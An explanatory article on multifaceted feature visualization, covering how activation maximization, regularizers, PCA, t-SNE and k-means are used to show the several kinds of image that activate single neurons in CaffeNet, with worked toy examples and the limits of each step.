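# Multifaceted feature visualization and the first evidence that one neuron in an image network can respond to several different things

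## Units, preferred images and top-activating images

Multifaceted feature visualization (MFV) is a method for finding out what a single artificial neuron in an image-recognition network responds to. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune published it in 2016. The method sorts the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly into groups of similar photographs, then synthesizes one picture for each group. In these pictures, neurons trained to signal a labelled category, such as "bell pepper", responded to many different appearances of it, and some neurons in earlier layers seemed to respond to unrelated things. Earlier methods had usually produced only one picture per neuron, which could make a neuron seem to detect a single thing.

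Researchers now call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Such neurons make it harder to understand a network by working out what each neuron is for, one at a time. The strength of the 2016 evidence for them depends on the network that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune studied and on the older techniques they built on.

### The network

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* used CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had reported that AlexNet sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with error rates well below the best earlier ones. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014), in *Caffe*, released a free software package with trained reference models, including AlexNet "with variations". Researchers could download one and study it without having to train it themselves,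 which is largely why so much early work on the insides of image networks concerns this one design.

The training data consisted of about 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection, each with one of 1,000 labels. Training adjusts the network's weights, about 60 million numbers in AlexNet, so that its output matches the labels more often. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) report that Caffe's pre-trained AlexNet had an error rate of 42.6%, counting only its top prediction for each image.

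A unit is one artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Units in the last layer output the total even if it is negative. A unit's output for a given image is called its activation.

CaffeNet has eight layers of units. The first five, conv1 to conv5, are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small windows of weights, called filters, across the image or the previous layer's output, and computes one activation per filter at each position. Each conv1 filter covers 11 by 11 pixels and moves four pixels at a time, which produces a 55 by 55 grid of activations. The grid from one filter is called a channel, and conv1 has 96 channels. A unit in a convolutional layer is a single position in one channel. All units in a channel share the same weights and respond to the same pattern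 in different places, so it is enough to study one of them.

Each layer takes its input from the layer before, so the patch of the photograph that can affect a unit widens from layer to layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, list the patch widths for AlexNet, whose layout CaffeNet follows: 11 pixels for a unit in conv1, 51 in conv2, 99 in conv3, 131 in conv4 and 163 in conv5. In the last three layers, fc6, fc7 and fc8, which are fully connected, every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before, so the whole photograph can affect each unit. Layers fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 units each. Layer fc8 has 1,000, one per label, and a final step called softmax converts their scores into probabilities.

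Training ties each fc8 unit, also called a class-output unit, to one label, so its intended role is known in advance. The bell pepper unit, for example, should have a high activation for bell peppers and a low one for everything else. Hidden units, which are the units in the other seven layers, have no assigned labels. What they respond to is a by-product of training the network to get the labels right, so researchers have to find out what each one responds to.

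### Two ways of finding out what a unit detects

The simpler way is to run a large set of real photographs through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and look at those with the highest activations. These top-activating images can be as varied as the dataset allows. Neuroscientists use much the same method with living neurons.

Top-activating images can be hard to interpret. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, pointed out that the researcher must decide how many images to keep and then work out what they have in common. They added that only part of each image may have produced the high activation, and that it is hard to tell which part by looking. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, give the example of a unit with a high activation for a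 picture of a lawn mower on grass, which could be responding to either the mower or the grass. Cropping helps in the first layers, where only a small patch of the image can affect a unit. By fc6 that patch is the entire image, so cropping to it removes nothing. The dataset may also not contain the picture that would settle the question.

Erhan and colleagues proposed to drop the photographs and compute an image instead, a technique they named activation maximization. The trained weights stay as they are, and the pixels become the thing to adjust. In its general form the technique looks for

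x* = arg max over x of [ activation(x) − R(x) ]

where x is an image, activation(x) is the chosen unit's output for that image, and R(x) is the regularizer, a penalty that keeps the image close to natural ones. The search typically starts from random pixels. The computer runs this noise through the network and notes the activation. It then works backwards through the layers (backpropagation, the same calculation that training uses) to get, for each pixel, the amount by which a small change in it would raise or lower the score. It moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score and starts over with the new image. Mahendran and Vedaldi run about 300 such rounds. The image at the end is the unit's preferred image.

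A formula gives the preferred image of a conv1 unit without any search, and deriving it shows why the penalty R is needed. While the unit is active, its output is a weighted sum of the pixels in its window, w·x, plus a constant. Without a penalty, no image gives the highest score, because doubling the contrast of x doubles w·x, and this can be repeated without limit. Let R(x) be λ‖x‖², the sum of the squared pixel values times a constant λ. The score is then highest where its slope is zero, at w − 2λx = 0, which gives x = w/(2λ). The preferred image is therefore the unit's own filter, scaled up or down. Erhan and colleagues make the same observation using a fixed limit on the size of x instead of a penalty. In later layers the activation is no longer a simple weighted sum and no such formula exists, so the preferred image has to be found by the step-by-step climb.

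Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks, using handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to the class-output units of a network similar to AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, with the penalty λ‖x‖². They maximized a unit's raw score rather than its softmax probability, because an image can also raise that probability by lowering the other 999 scores, which would show little about the class itself. In 2015 Jason Yosinski and colleagues applied the technique to intermediate layers too, with better regularizers. The MFV experiments used their trained copy of CaffeNet.

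### Noise, and how regularizers suppress it

With no regularizer, or a weak one, activation maximization raises the activation but produces an image nobody can recognize. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, describes the typical result as an image full of noise and high-frequency patterns that the network responds to strongly.

In the 2014 fooling experiments, Nguyen and colleagues began with random static and used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates pixel values at random and keeps the changes that raise the network's confidence in some class. After 20,000 rounds the images still looked like static to a person, but the network's confidence was 99% or more for 45 of the 1,000 classes. A second version of the algorithm, which tends to produce regular patterns, did much better, with a median confidence of about 88% across the classes. Its images were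 also unrecognizable, though a viewer who knew the intended class could sometimes pick out a fragment of it, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball".

Part of the explanation is the size of the search space. An image of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel consists of 154,587 numbers, and hardly any of the possible settings of those numbers resemble a photograph. Training constrained the network's behaviour on photographs and left it more or less arbitrary on other images, which is where an unrestricted search will mostly end up. Small changes also add up. If an activation were just a weighted sum of pixel values, shifting every value by a barely visible amount in the direction of its weight would raise the activation by that amount times the combined size of all 154,587 weights. The total increase could be large even though each change was tiny, and the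 picture would look like static. Real units behave approximately like weighted sums when the changes to an image are small. *Feature Visualization* also attributes some of the noise to the network's architecture, because layers that skip pixels or pool them together leave checkerboard patterns in the backward calculation. It concludes that the noise is still not fully understood.

Three regularizers recur in the work around MFV. Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours between steps of the search, so that fine static fades before it builds up. Total variation penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patches of colour. Jitter randomly shifts the whole image by a few pixels before each step, so that a pattern which raises the activation only in one exact alignment does not accumulate. Blurring and jitter are procedures rather than terms in a formula, but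 R is a reasonable shorthand for all three. Each has drawbacks; blurring and total variation, for instance, weaken the sharp edges of real objects along with the noise.

So a preferred image depends on both the unit and the regularizer, and the choice of regularizer has changed what researchers concluded about networks. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues inferred from the repeated fragments in their fooling images that networks tend to learn parts and textures rather than the overall structure of objects. Two years later, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the hand-made penalties with a second network that had learned to generate realistic images, and the preferred images of class-output units now showed whole, well-arranged objects. They took this as evidence against the earlier inference and argued that the structure came from the network under study, not from the generator. They reported that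 they had chosen their settings by trying many at random and keeping those that gave the best-looking pictures. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable it was, so a clearer preferred image is not necessarily a more faithful one.

Within those limits, activation maximization helps show whether the lawn mower unit responds to grass. The search starts from noise and adds only what raises the activation or what the regularizer favours. A penalty on rough pixels shouldn't favour grass in particular. If the unit's preferred image contains grass, as it did when Nguyen and colleagues made one, then grass very probably contributes to the activation and doesn't just happen to lie under lawn mowers.

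The technique sacrifices variety because each step-by-step climb ends on one peak and gives no sign of whether there are others. In Erhan and colleagues' small networks, different random starts mostly led to the same pattern, so one picture per unit seemed enough. A researcher can see at a glance that a set of top-activating images contains several kinds of picture, but not what in each kind activated the unit. MFV uses real images to find the different kinds and synthetic images to show what matters in each.

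### Three tools for sorting images

Sorting photographs into kinds requires a measure of how similar two photographs are. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly, because moving a dog slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel. It works better to compare their layer codes. A layer code is the list of activations of all the units in one layer for one image, which in fc7 contains 4,096 numbers. Jia and colleagues arranged ImageNet's validation photographs on a two-dimensional map using features extracted from a deep network, and broad categories of object separated clearly.

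Principal component analysis (PCA) makes each photograph's list of 4,096 activations easier to work with by shortening it. It treats each photograph as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. PCA finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. When many activations rise and fall together, a researcher can keep only each point's position along the first few dozen directions and still preserve most of the variation.

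The next tool, t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), draws the cloud on a flat map. It converts the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then moves the points around on the map until the probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. Photographs with similar codes end up close together. The maps are easy to over-read because neither the size of a clump nor the distance between two clumps means anything, and some settings produce clumps from data that have none.

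K-means divides points into groups. The user picks a number k, and the computer places k provisional centres, often at random. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The procedure always stops, but not always at the best possible division, and different starting centres can give different groups. The choice of k matters more. With k set to 10, the procedure divides the points into ten groups whether they form ten real clumps or one shapeless cloud, so the number of groups is no evidence of how many different things a unit responds to.

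## Why one preferred image hides a unit's other triggers

A trigger is any kind of image content that strongly activates a unit. When the photographs that activate a unit fall into distinct types, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune call each type a facet. For example, a bell pepper unit might have one facet for red peppers and another for green ones. Activation maximization tends to show only one facet or an odd mixture of several. This has more than one cause, and fixing one can do nothing to fix another.

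### The best image and the merely good ones

Activation maximization returns a single image, but a researcher usually wants to know about all the images that activate a unit strongly. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, point out that a unit's most exciting images are only a few of the vast set that activate it strongly. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) had already criticized Erhan and colleagues' technique for giving no information about a unit's invariances, meaning the changes to an image that leave the activation roughly the same.

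Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, illustrate the problem with two kinds of cell from the visual cortex. Both respond to a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes. A simple cell responds only when the stripes have a certain angle, width and position within the patch. A complex cell also requires a certain angle and width, but the stripes can be anywhere in the patch. In the model that Hubel and Wiesel proposed in the 1960s, a complex cell pools several simple cells that prefer different positions. The pooling is never perfectly even, so one position produces a slightly higher response than the rest. In the version that Cadena and colleagues simulated, the response stayed above 80% of its maximum at every position, but four of their six searches ended on the same single best image. A researcher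 who looked only at that image would see one striped patch, just as for a simple cell, and would miss that the complex cell responds to the stripes at other positions too.

The images that strongly activate the complex cell form a ridge, so one can be changed gradually into another without losing much activation. Other units may have separate peaks with low activation between them. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) mentions both shapes and concludes that in either case no single prototype fully represents the concept.

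A unit's preferred image can also be very different from any photograph. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) searched for preferred images with a genetic algorithm and an image-generating network. For CaffeNet's goldfish unit, the best of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs produced an activation of 40.55, while the best synthetic image produced 72.42. Such an extreme image may be a poor guide to how the unit responds to ordinary pictures of goldfish.

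Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, call activation maximization "mode-seeking", a mode being a peak of a probability distribution. They would rather describe a unit by the whole distribution

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z

where p(x) is how probable the image x is among natural images, s(x) is the activation, β sets how much the activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Every natural image keeps some weight, and images with higher activations gain weight relative to the others. Taking logarithms shows the connection with the older technique. The highest point of q is the image that maximizes s(x) + log p(x)/β, which is an activation minus a penalty for being unlike a natural image. A preferred image is roughly that one point, and everything else in the distribution is lost.

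### An illustration with two triggers

This made-up example shows how the search behaves when a unit has two triggers. Suppose an image consists of only two non-negative numbers, x₁ and x₂, the amounts of two triggers in it. The score is the unit's activation minus the penalty, x₁² + x₂². Unit A outputs the larger of 3x₁ and 2x₂, and Unit B outputs 3x₁ + 2x₂.

| Image (x₁, x₂) | Penalty | A's activation | A's score | B's activation | B's score |
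|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0): first trigger alone | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| (0, 1): second trigger alone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1.5, 1): both triggers | 3.25 | 4.5 | 1.25 | 6.5 | 3.25 |

For unit A, the result depends on which term is larger at the start. If 3x₁ is larger, x₂ adds nothing to the activation but increases the penalty, so the search shrinks it to zero. The search raises x₁ to 1.5, beyond which the penalty would grow faster than the activation, and ends at (1.5, 0) with a score of 2.25. If 2x₂ is larger, the same reasoning leads to (0, 1), with a score of 1. Any small change to that image lowers the score, so the search stops there even though (1.5, 0) scores higher.

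The line x₂ = 1.5x₁, which makes an angle of 56.3 degrees with the x₁ axis, separates the starting points that lead to one peak from those that lead to the other. If the starting directions are spread evenly over the 90 degrees between the axes, about 63% of searches reach the stronger trigger. The chance that ten random starts all reach it is only about 1%, so ten starts would almost certainly find both triggers. But if only 1% of starts led to the weaker trigger, ten starts would miss it about nine times out of ten.

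Unit B's score can be rewritten as 3.25 − (x₁ − 1.5)² − (x₂ − 1)². This has one peak, at (1.5, 1), and every search ends there, so new starting points can't separate B's triggers as they can A's. The preferred image is a blend of both triggers. If real images only ever contain one trigger at a time, the network has never processed such a blend, and a researcher could easily mistake B for a detector of that combination.

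The first two rows of the table are the same for both units, so no set of photographs, however large, can distinguish A from B if the triggers never occur together in it.

The example penalizes each trigger separately, so there is always room for both, but two objects in a real picture compete for space. Suppose the penalty is instead (x₁ + x₂)², which depends on the total amount of content. Increasing x₁ now adds as much to the penalty as increasing x₂ by the same amount, but it raises B's response by 3 for every 2 that x₂ would add, so the best image contains only the first trigger. B's only peak moves to (1.5, 0), and the second trigger is missing from the preferred image wherever the search begins. A unit that adds up evidence for two things can therefore have a preferred image that clearly shows just one.

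### Competition on a real canvas

Nguyen and colleagues built something close to unit B in their work with an image-generating network. They added the activations of two class-output units and searched for an image that raised the sum. Often one unit dominated. They write that if the bell pepper unit is easier to activate than the candle unit, the image shows only a bell pepper. The shared-space version of the example behaves the same way, although they did not test whether space was the reason for their result. To get both objects, they had to add a penalty on the difference between the two activations. Some searches then produced coherent scenes, such as a brambling (a kind of finch) sitting on a dining table, and others produced images of one object in the colours of the other.

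A single image can still mix several facets. The layers below a class-output unit process the image in patches, so a search can raise the unit's activation by adding the skin of a red pepper in one corner and of a green pepper in another. Total variation and jitter do little to keep distant parts of the image consistent. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune argue that earlier methods produced images with mismatched colours and parts because they ignored facets.

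Mahendran and Vedaldi had described their own pictures of classes as "fragmented and scrambled", which they took as a sign that the network tolerates hidden parts and changes of pose. Both explanations could be right. If a unit responds to a beak almost anywhere in the frame, several beaks may well activate it more than one does, whether or not they belong to the same bird.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether varied training photographs lead to odd preferred images. For some classes, the unit's preferred image was not what they called canonical. It showed a school bus off to the side, for example, or only patches of a dog's fur. They took five such classes, moved the canonical photographs from each into a new class, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. The preferred images for the new classes were canonical, including an entire school bus with wheels and windows and a terrier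 standing on its feet. The preferred images for the classes with the leftover photographs were still odd.

Canonical photographs made up only 2% of the original school bus class, 3% of tabby cats, 4% of Irish terriers, 6% of hartebeests and 18% of cups. In five classes whose pictures often came out canonical, the share ranged from 19% for joysticks to 49% for bramblings. This is good evidence that a rare facet can be missing from a unit's preferred images even though the same method can draw it. The share can't be the only factor, because cups and joysticks had almost the same share, but only joysticks often produced canonical pictures.

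Mixtures also appear in much newer networks. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) presents preferred images for single channels in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a network that generates pictures from text. One channel's images combined eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. The dataset images for it were all of animals, including dogs, cats and bears. It is unclear from the preferred images alone whether the mixture is a true blend, as with unit B, or a patchwork of separate triggers that happened to appear side by side. The search also pushed the channel's activation to 14.3, above its normal range of 3 to 5, so the mixture may have little to do with how the channel behaves in ordinary use.

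### What different random starts produce

Repeating the search from new random images can fail to reveal a unit's other triggers. Erhan and colleagues' searches mostly found the same pattern for a given unit, which naturally suggested that the unit had only one. But in the example with two triggers, searches on unit B always find the same pattern, and searches on a unit like A nearly always do too if nearly all the starting images lead to one trigger. The handwritten digits that Erhan and colleagues used are also centred and all about the same size, so they leave less room for variety than photographs do.

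In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) reproduced this tendency in large, CaffeNet-like networks, using the earlier image generator. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly every search produced a close-up of a plant against a green background, varying slightly in angle or number of flowers. The nine training photographs with the highest activations looked much like that too, but photographs picked at random from the class were more varied. The searches consistently found the type of image that activates the unit most and left out the rest of the class.

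Random starting images may also be less varied than they seem. Two images of static differ in nearly every pixel, but neither contains anything like a flower or a leaf, and the network's later layers may respond to both in much the same way. A hundred random starts could then work much like one start repeated a hundred times. This would explain why searches in practice agree more often than the 63% in the example, where the starts were spread out. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, reports this agreement as a common observation and lists several techniques for avoiding it.

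Two other studies, however, got different images from different random starts. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran four random starts for each of a few units and found differences in both geometry and style. The four pictures for one unit looked like variants of a vehicle's wheel. Xiao and Kreiman repeated their searches from ten random sets of starting images. The final activations varied by less than 10% (one standard deviation), but the images differed in their pixels. These results conflict less with Erhan and colleagues' than they seem to, because the four pictures from Mahendran and Vedaldi's unit all resembled wheels. Random starts can show some of the variety within one trigger and still miss a second trigger.

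Xiao and Kreiman also took two optimized images of the same CaffeNet unit, made a series of intermediate images in the generator's internal code, and recorded the unit's activation for each. In layers fc6 and fc8 in particular, the halfway image activated the unit less than either of the two optimized images did. In the example, unit A's score falls to about 0.69 on the straight line between its two peaks, lower than at either end. But a dip doesn't prove that a unit has two different triggers. If the images that strongly activate the unit lie along a curved ridge, activation drops on a straight line between two of them because the line leaves the ridge, even though it would stay high on a path along the ridge. Xiao and Kreiman leave both possibilities open.

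### Starting between two facets

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ran a more direct test, described in the supplement to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. They chose two real images from different facets of the same class-output unit and made a series of eight starting images that changed gradually from one to the other. Then they ran activation maximization from each, with the same settings as in their main experiments. They wanted to know whether starting in the middle would produce a mixture of the two facets or only one of them.

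In this example, the two kinds of unit should give different results if eight searches start from evenly spaced points on the line from (0, 1) to (1.5, 0). For unit A, the three searches that start nearest the weaker trigger should end there, the other five should end at the stronger trigger, and none should end in between. For unit B, all eight should end at the same image.

The researchers tried cases including ostriches, fishing reels and bell peppers. The search usually settled on one facet rather than producing a hybrid, which is how unit A behaves. They attribute this to the search moving towards whichever facet becomes dominant and erasing what remains of the other. The starting image influenced the result less than one might expect. When the ostrich searches began from either of two unblended photographs, they stayed within that photograph's facet but redrew the bird completely, and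 both ended with more than one ostrich. The researchers attribute the redrawing to the optimization itself, together with total variation and jitter.

Sometimes the search ended in a facet that neither photograph showed, as can happen when a unit has a third trigger that is easier to reach than the two shown. A starting image therefore makes the search more likely to end in a particular facet but doesn't guarantee it, and the same is true of the averages of several photographs from which MFV begins its searches.

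The experiment covers a handful of units, and each picture's facet was judged by eye. All of them were class-output units, which training pushes to respond to any one appearance of a labelled thing, so their resemblance to unit A is not surprising. Hidden units have no labels, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found that for some of them, searches starting from quite different photographs converged on nearly the same picture, as they would for unit B.

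## Facets, and the 2016 algorithm that draws one image for each

To start a search in a particular facet, a researcher has to know which facets the unit has. MFV looks for them in real photographs.

### Types of image and clusters of codes

In their 2019 survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune call a unit multifaceted if it "responds strongly to multiple distinct types of stimuli". One of their examples is a CaffeNet unit that responds to both human and lion faces. Another, from neuroscience, is a cell in the human brain that responded to the actress Halle Berry's face, to pictures of her in costume and to her printed name.

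The definition does not specify how different two types must be. Red and green peppers probably count as two types, but it is unclear whether whole and sliced red peppers do, or red peppers on a plate and in a basket. One person could sort a set of photographs into three types and another could sort the same set into thirty without either making a mistake.

MFV uses clusters of layer codes in place of types of image because a computer can find clusters. If two photographs have similar codes in one layer, the later layers receive similar input and handle them in much the same way. But a cluster may not match a facet exactly, since it can contain two types of image, or only part of one. MFV also selects the photographs of a class by label, not by how strongly they activate the unit, so it would draw a picture for a cluster of bell pepper photographs even if the bell pepper unit barely responded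 to them.

### An earlier method that blocked part of the network

Wei, Zhou and colleagues had already tried to show several versions of one class in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (2015). Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune describe that earlier method as masking part of the backpropagation pathway.

Setting the backward signal to zero at some fc7 units stops those units from affecting how the search changes the pixels, though they still contribute to the activation. The picture mainly shows what the remaining units respond to, and zeroing the signal at a different set of units can give a different picture.

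In the example with two triggers, unit B's output is 3x₁ + 2x₂, and every ordinary search ends at (1.5, 1), a blend of both triggers. If the researcher masks x₁ by blocking the backward signal to it, the penalty shrinks x₁ to zero and the search ends at (0, 1), which shows the second trigger alone. Masking x₂ instead leads to (1.5, 0). Masking can separate triggers that no choice of starting image can separate, but only if they reach the unit by different routes and the researcher knows which routes to block. Layer fc7 alone has 4,096 units, far too many to try every combination of blocked units.

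Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune call any algorithm that visualizes different facets of a unit "multifaceted feature visualization", and they say this one is the first they know of. They object that it had shown only two facets per class-output unit and gave no systematic way to find more.

*Feature Visualization* gives a different account of the same work, in which Wei and colleagues recorded activations over the whole training set, clustered them, and then searched for an image to match the centre of each cluster. The two accounts may refer to different experiments in the same paper. If the *Feature Visualization* account is right, clustering was not new in 2016, and the main change in MFV was to use each cluster as a starting point instead of a target. A starting point, unlike a target, has no further influence once the search has moved away from it. *The Mind's Eye* (Stergiou, 2021) later combined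 the two, using a weighted average of a cluster's images as the starting point and a weighted average of their activations as the target.

### The algorithm for a class-output unit

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune released their code and presented MFV in New York in June 2016, at the *2016 Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning*, part of the International Conference on Machine Learning. (The workshop's best-paper award went to a debugging tool for language models, described in *Visual Tools for Debugging Neural Language Models* (2016).) For a class such as bell pepper, the algorithm has six steps:

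1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of bell peppers through CaffeNet and record the fc7 code of each.
2. Shorten each code from 4,096 numbers to 50 with PCA.
3. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means.
5. For each cluster, take the 15 photographs nearest its centre and average them pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximization on the bell pepper unit from each average.

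This produces ten preferred images, one for each cluster.

The codes come from fc7 because that layer is directly below the class-output units and contains everything they receive. The bell pepper unit's activation is w·c + b, where c is the fc7 code, w is the unit's list of weights and b is a constant. This weighted sum reduces the code to one number, and many different codes give the same result. If a code had only two numbers and both weights were 1, two photographs with the codes (5, 0) and (0, 5) would produce the same activation, even though their codes are far apart.

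However, distances between codes count all 4,096 activations equally, even though the unit gives them different weights. Two bell pepper photographs could land in different clusters because of fc7 units whose weights to the bell pepper unit are close to zero, and the difference between the clusters would then be irrelevant to that unit. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by multiplying each activation by its weight before clustering.

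PCA reduces the computation needed for the next step, t-SNE. A straightforward version of t-SNE computes a distance for each of the 844,350 pairs among 1,300 photographs. With 50 numbers per photograph, each distance takes about one-eightieth as much work as it would without PCA. PCA also discards the directions with the least spread, which often reflect the peculiarities of a few photographs.

A rare facet can look like such a peculiarity. If a share p of the photographs lies at a distance d from the rest, the variance along the line between the two groups is p(1 − p)d², ignoring the spread within each group. An even split gives 0.25d². A facet with 2% of the photographs, the share of canonical pictures in the original school bus class, gives about 0.02d², roughly a thirteenth as much. PCA is therefore more likely to lose what distinguishes the rare facet.

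The t-SNE map lets a researcher look at the groups. It also suits k-means, which works best on round groups of similar size, because t-SNE expands dense clusters and contracts sparse ones. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) mapped two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the two came out about the same size.

### Why an average of fifteen

Averaging preserves what the photographs in a cluster have in common and blurs the rest. If a detail varies independently between photographs, averaging n of them reduces its contrast by a factor of √n, so about a quarter of the contrast remains with 15 photographs and about 7% with 200. The background colour and the rough position of the object survive if most of the photographs share them. The result is a blurred image of the facet, to which activation maximization adds the details. Using the photographs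 nearest the centre of the cluster also keeps borderline cases out of the average.

The researchers also tried averages of 1, 50, 100 and 200 images. A single photograph has plenty of detail, but the ostrich searches in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* showed that only its colour scheme, overall structure and theme survive the search. With 1,300 photographs divided into ten clusters, each cluster contains 130 on average, so the 200 photographs nearest a cluster's centre would usually include some from neighbouring clusters.

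Stergiou averages only the ten images nearest each centre and gives more weight to the closest ones, so that the result is more typical of the cluster. Neither ten nor fifteen is based on theory. The best number presumably depends on how similar the photographs in a cluster are, since fifteen photographs of goldfish against the same dark water will blur much less when averaged than fifteen photographs of kitchens.

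It is also unclear why starting from an average improves the pictures as much as it does. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* calls its observations on this "not conclusive" and leaves the question to later research. An average might help by directing the search to one facet, so that it no longer mixes several. It might also help by providing a large, smooth object in a plausible place, which the search would have trouble building from noise. The search can still change the object's outline, since a cheeseburger and a milk can both came out smaller than their average images suggested.

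### Raising the activation, then smoothing

The search in the last step of the algorithm alternates between two operations. It changes the pixels so as to raise the activation, then smooths the image by lowering its total variation. In symbols, one round is

x′ = x + ε · ∂a/∂x

x_new = r(x′)

where x is the current image, a is the unit's activation, ε is the step size and r is the smoothing operation. Another option is to put total variation into the regularizer R and subtract its slope in the same step that raises the activation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* points out that a separate operation is more flexible, because r can then be a procedure that has no slope to compute.

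Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, define total variation for one colour channel as

TV(x) = Σ [ (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² ]^(β/2)

where x(i, j) is the pixel in row i and column j, and the sum runs over the whole image. Take a single row of ten pixels and let β be 1. If the pixels alternate between 0 and 1, there are nine jumps and the total is 9. If five zeros are followed by five ones, there is one jump and the total is 1. Lowering total variation therefore removes static much faster than it removes the outline of an object.

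The exponent β determines whether a sharp edge is penalised more than a gradual change. Suppose the brightness rises by 10 along a row. With β at 1, the penalty is 10 whether the rise happens in one jump or in ten steps of 1. With β at 2, the penalty is 100 for the single jump but still 10 for the ten small steps. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that with β at 1 their pictures had small bright spikes, partly because the network skips pixels. Raising β to 2 removed the spikes but washed out the pictures.

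Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced center-biased regularization to discourage a second or third pepper from appearing in the image. It concentrates the changes near the middle, so that one object can develop there. Stergiou, who reused the idea as a mask on the backward signal, says its purpose is to reduce clutter and duplicated features.

The 2019 survey lists center-biased regularization and the mean-image start as separate ways of making pictures more coherent, and says that both depend on heuristics and add settings for the researcher to choose. The bias towards the centre would also make it harder for the search to draw a facet such as a market crate full of peppers. A single pepper in the middle of such a picture is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds best to single, centred peppers.

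### Changes for hidden units

A hidden unit has no ready-made set of photographs to cluster, so MFV runs the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through the network and keeps the 1,000 that activate the unit most. This fits the definition of a facet better than selecting by label does, because it chooses photographs by the unit's response.

The cut-off can still exclude a facet. Suppose 5% of the validation photographs, or 2,500, show dogs, and a unit responds to all of them slightly more than to anything else. The top 1,000 will then all show dogs, even if the unit responds almost as strongly to cars. The cut-off can also let in images that activate the unit much less. If only 100 photographs show what the unit responds to most, the other 900 images in the top 1,000 may be of this kind, and MFV will cluster those and draw pictures for them too.

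The layer code for a hidden unit comes from the unit's own layer. In fc6 and fc7, it is again a list of 4,096 numbers. In a convolutional layer, MFV uses only one column, which is the activation of every channel at the unit's position in the grid. Layer conv5, for instance, has 256 channels on a 13 by 13 grid, so the code has 256 numbers instead of the 43,264 in the full layer.

All 256 units in the column take their input from the same patch of the photograph, so their activations depend only on what can affect the unit under study. A code from the complete layer would also depend on the surroundings. If a unit responded to dogs' eyes, MFV might then separate photographs of dogs on lawns from those of dogs on sofas, even though the lawn and the sofa lay outside the patch.

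### Clusters that exist only on the map

K-means works on the t-SNE map and not on the codes themselves, so any distortion in the map affects the clusters. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson demonstrated such distortion with 500 points drawn at random from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions, which has no clusters. t-SNE has a perplexity setting, which is roughly the number of close neighbours it assumes for each point. With perplexity at 2, the map seemed to show dramatic clusters, while at 30 the points were spread fairly evenly. Typical values are between 5 and 50, so a careful user would probably avoid that particular mistake.

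Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE exaggerates clusters, provably*, show that the problem goes deeper than a badly chosen setting. They measure clustering with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all points. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means that the clusters are hardly separate. One of their examples is a set of 100 points in 100 dimensions whose t-SNE map shows two tight, distant clumps. On the map the score is 0.918, but for the original points it is 0.006.

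This can happen because adding a constant to all the squared distances doesn't affect t-SNE's map. t-SNE first gives each point j a probability of being a neighbour of point i, proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. If every d² grows by the same amount C, every exponential shrinks by the same factor, exp(−C/2σ²). This factor cancels when t-SNE divides the exponentials by their sum, so neither the probabilities nor the map changes.

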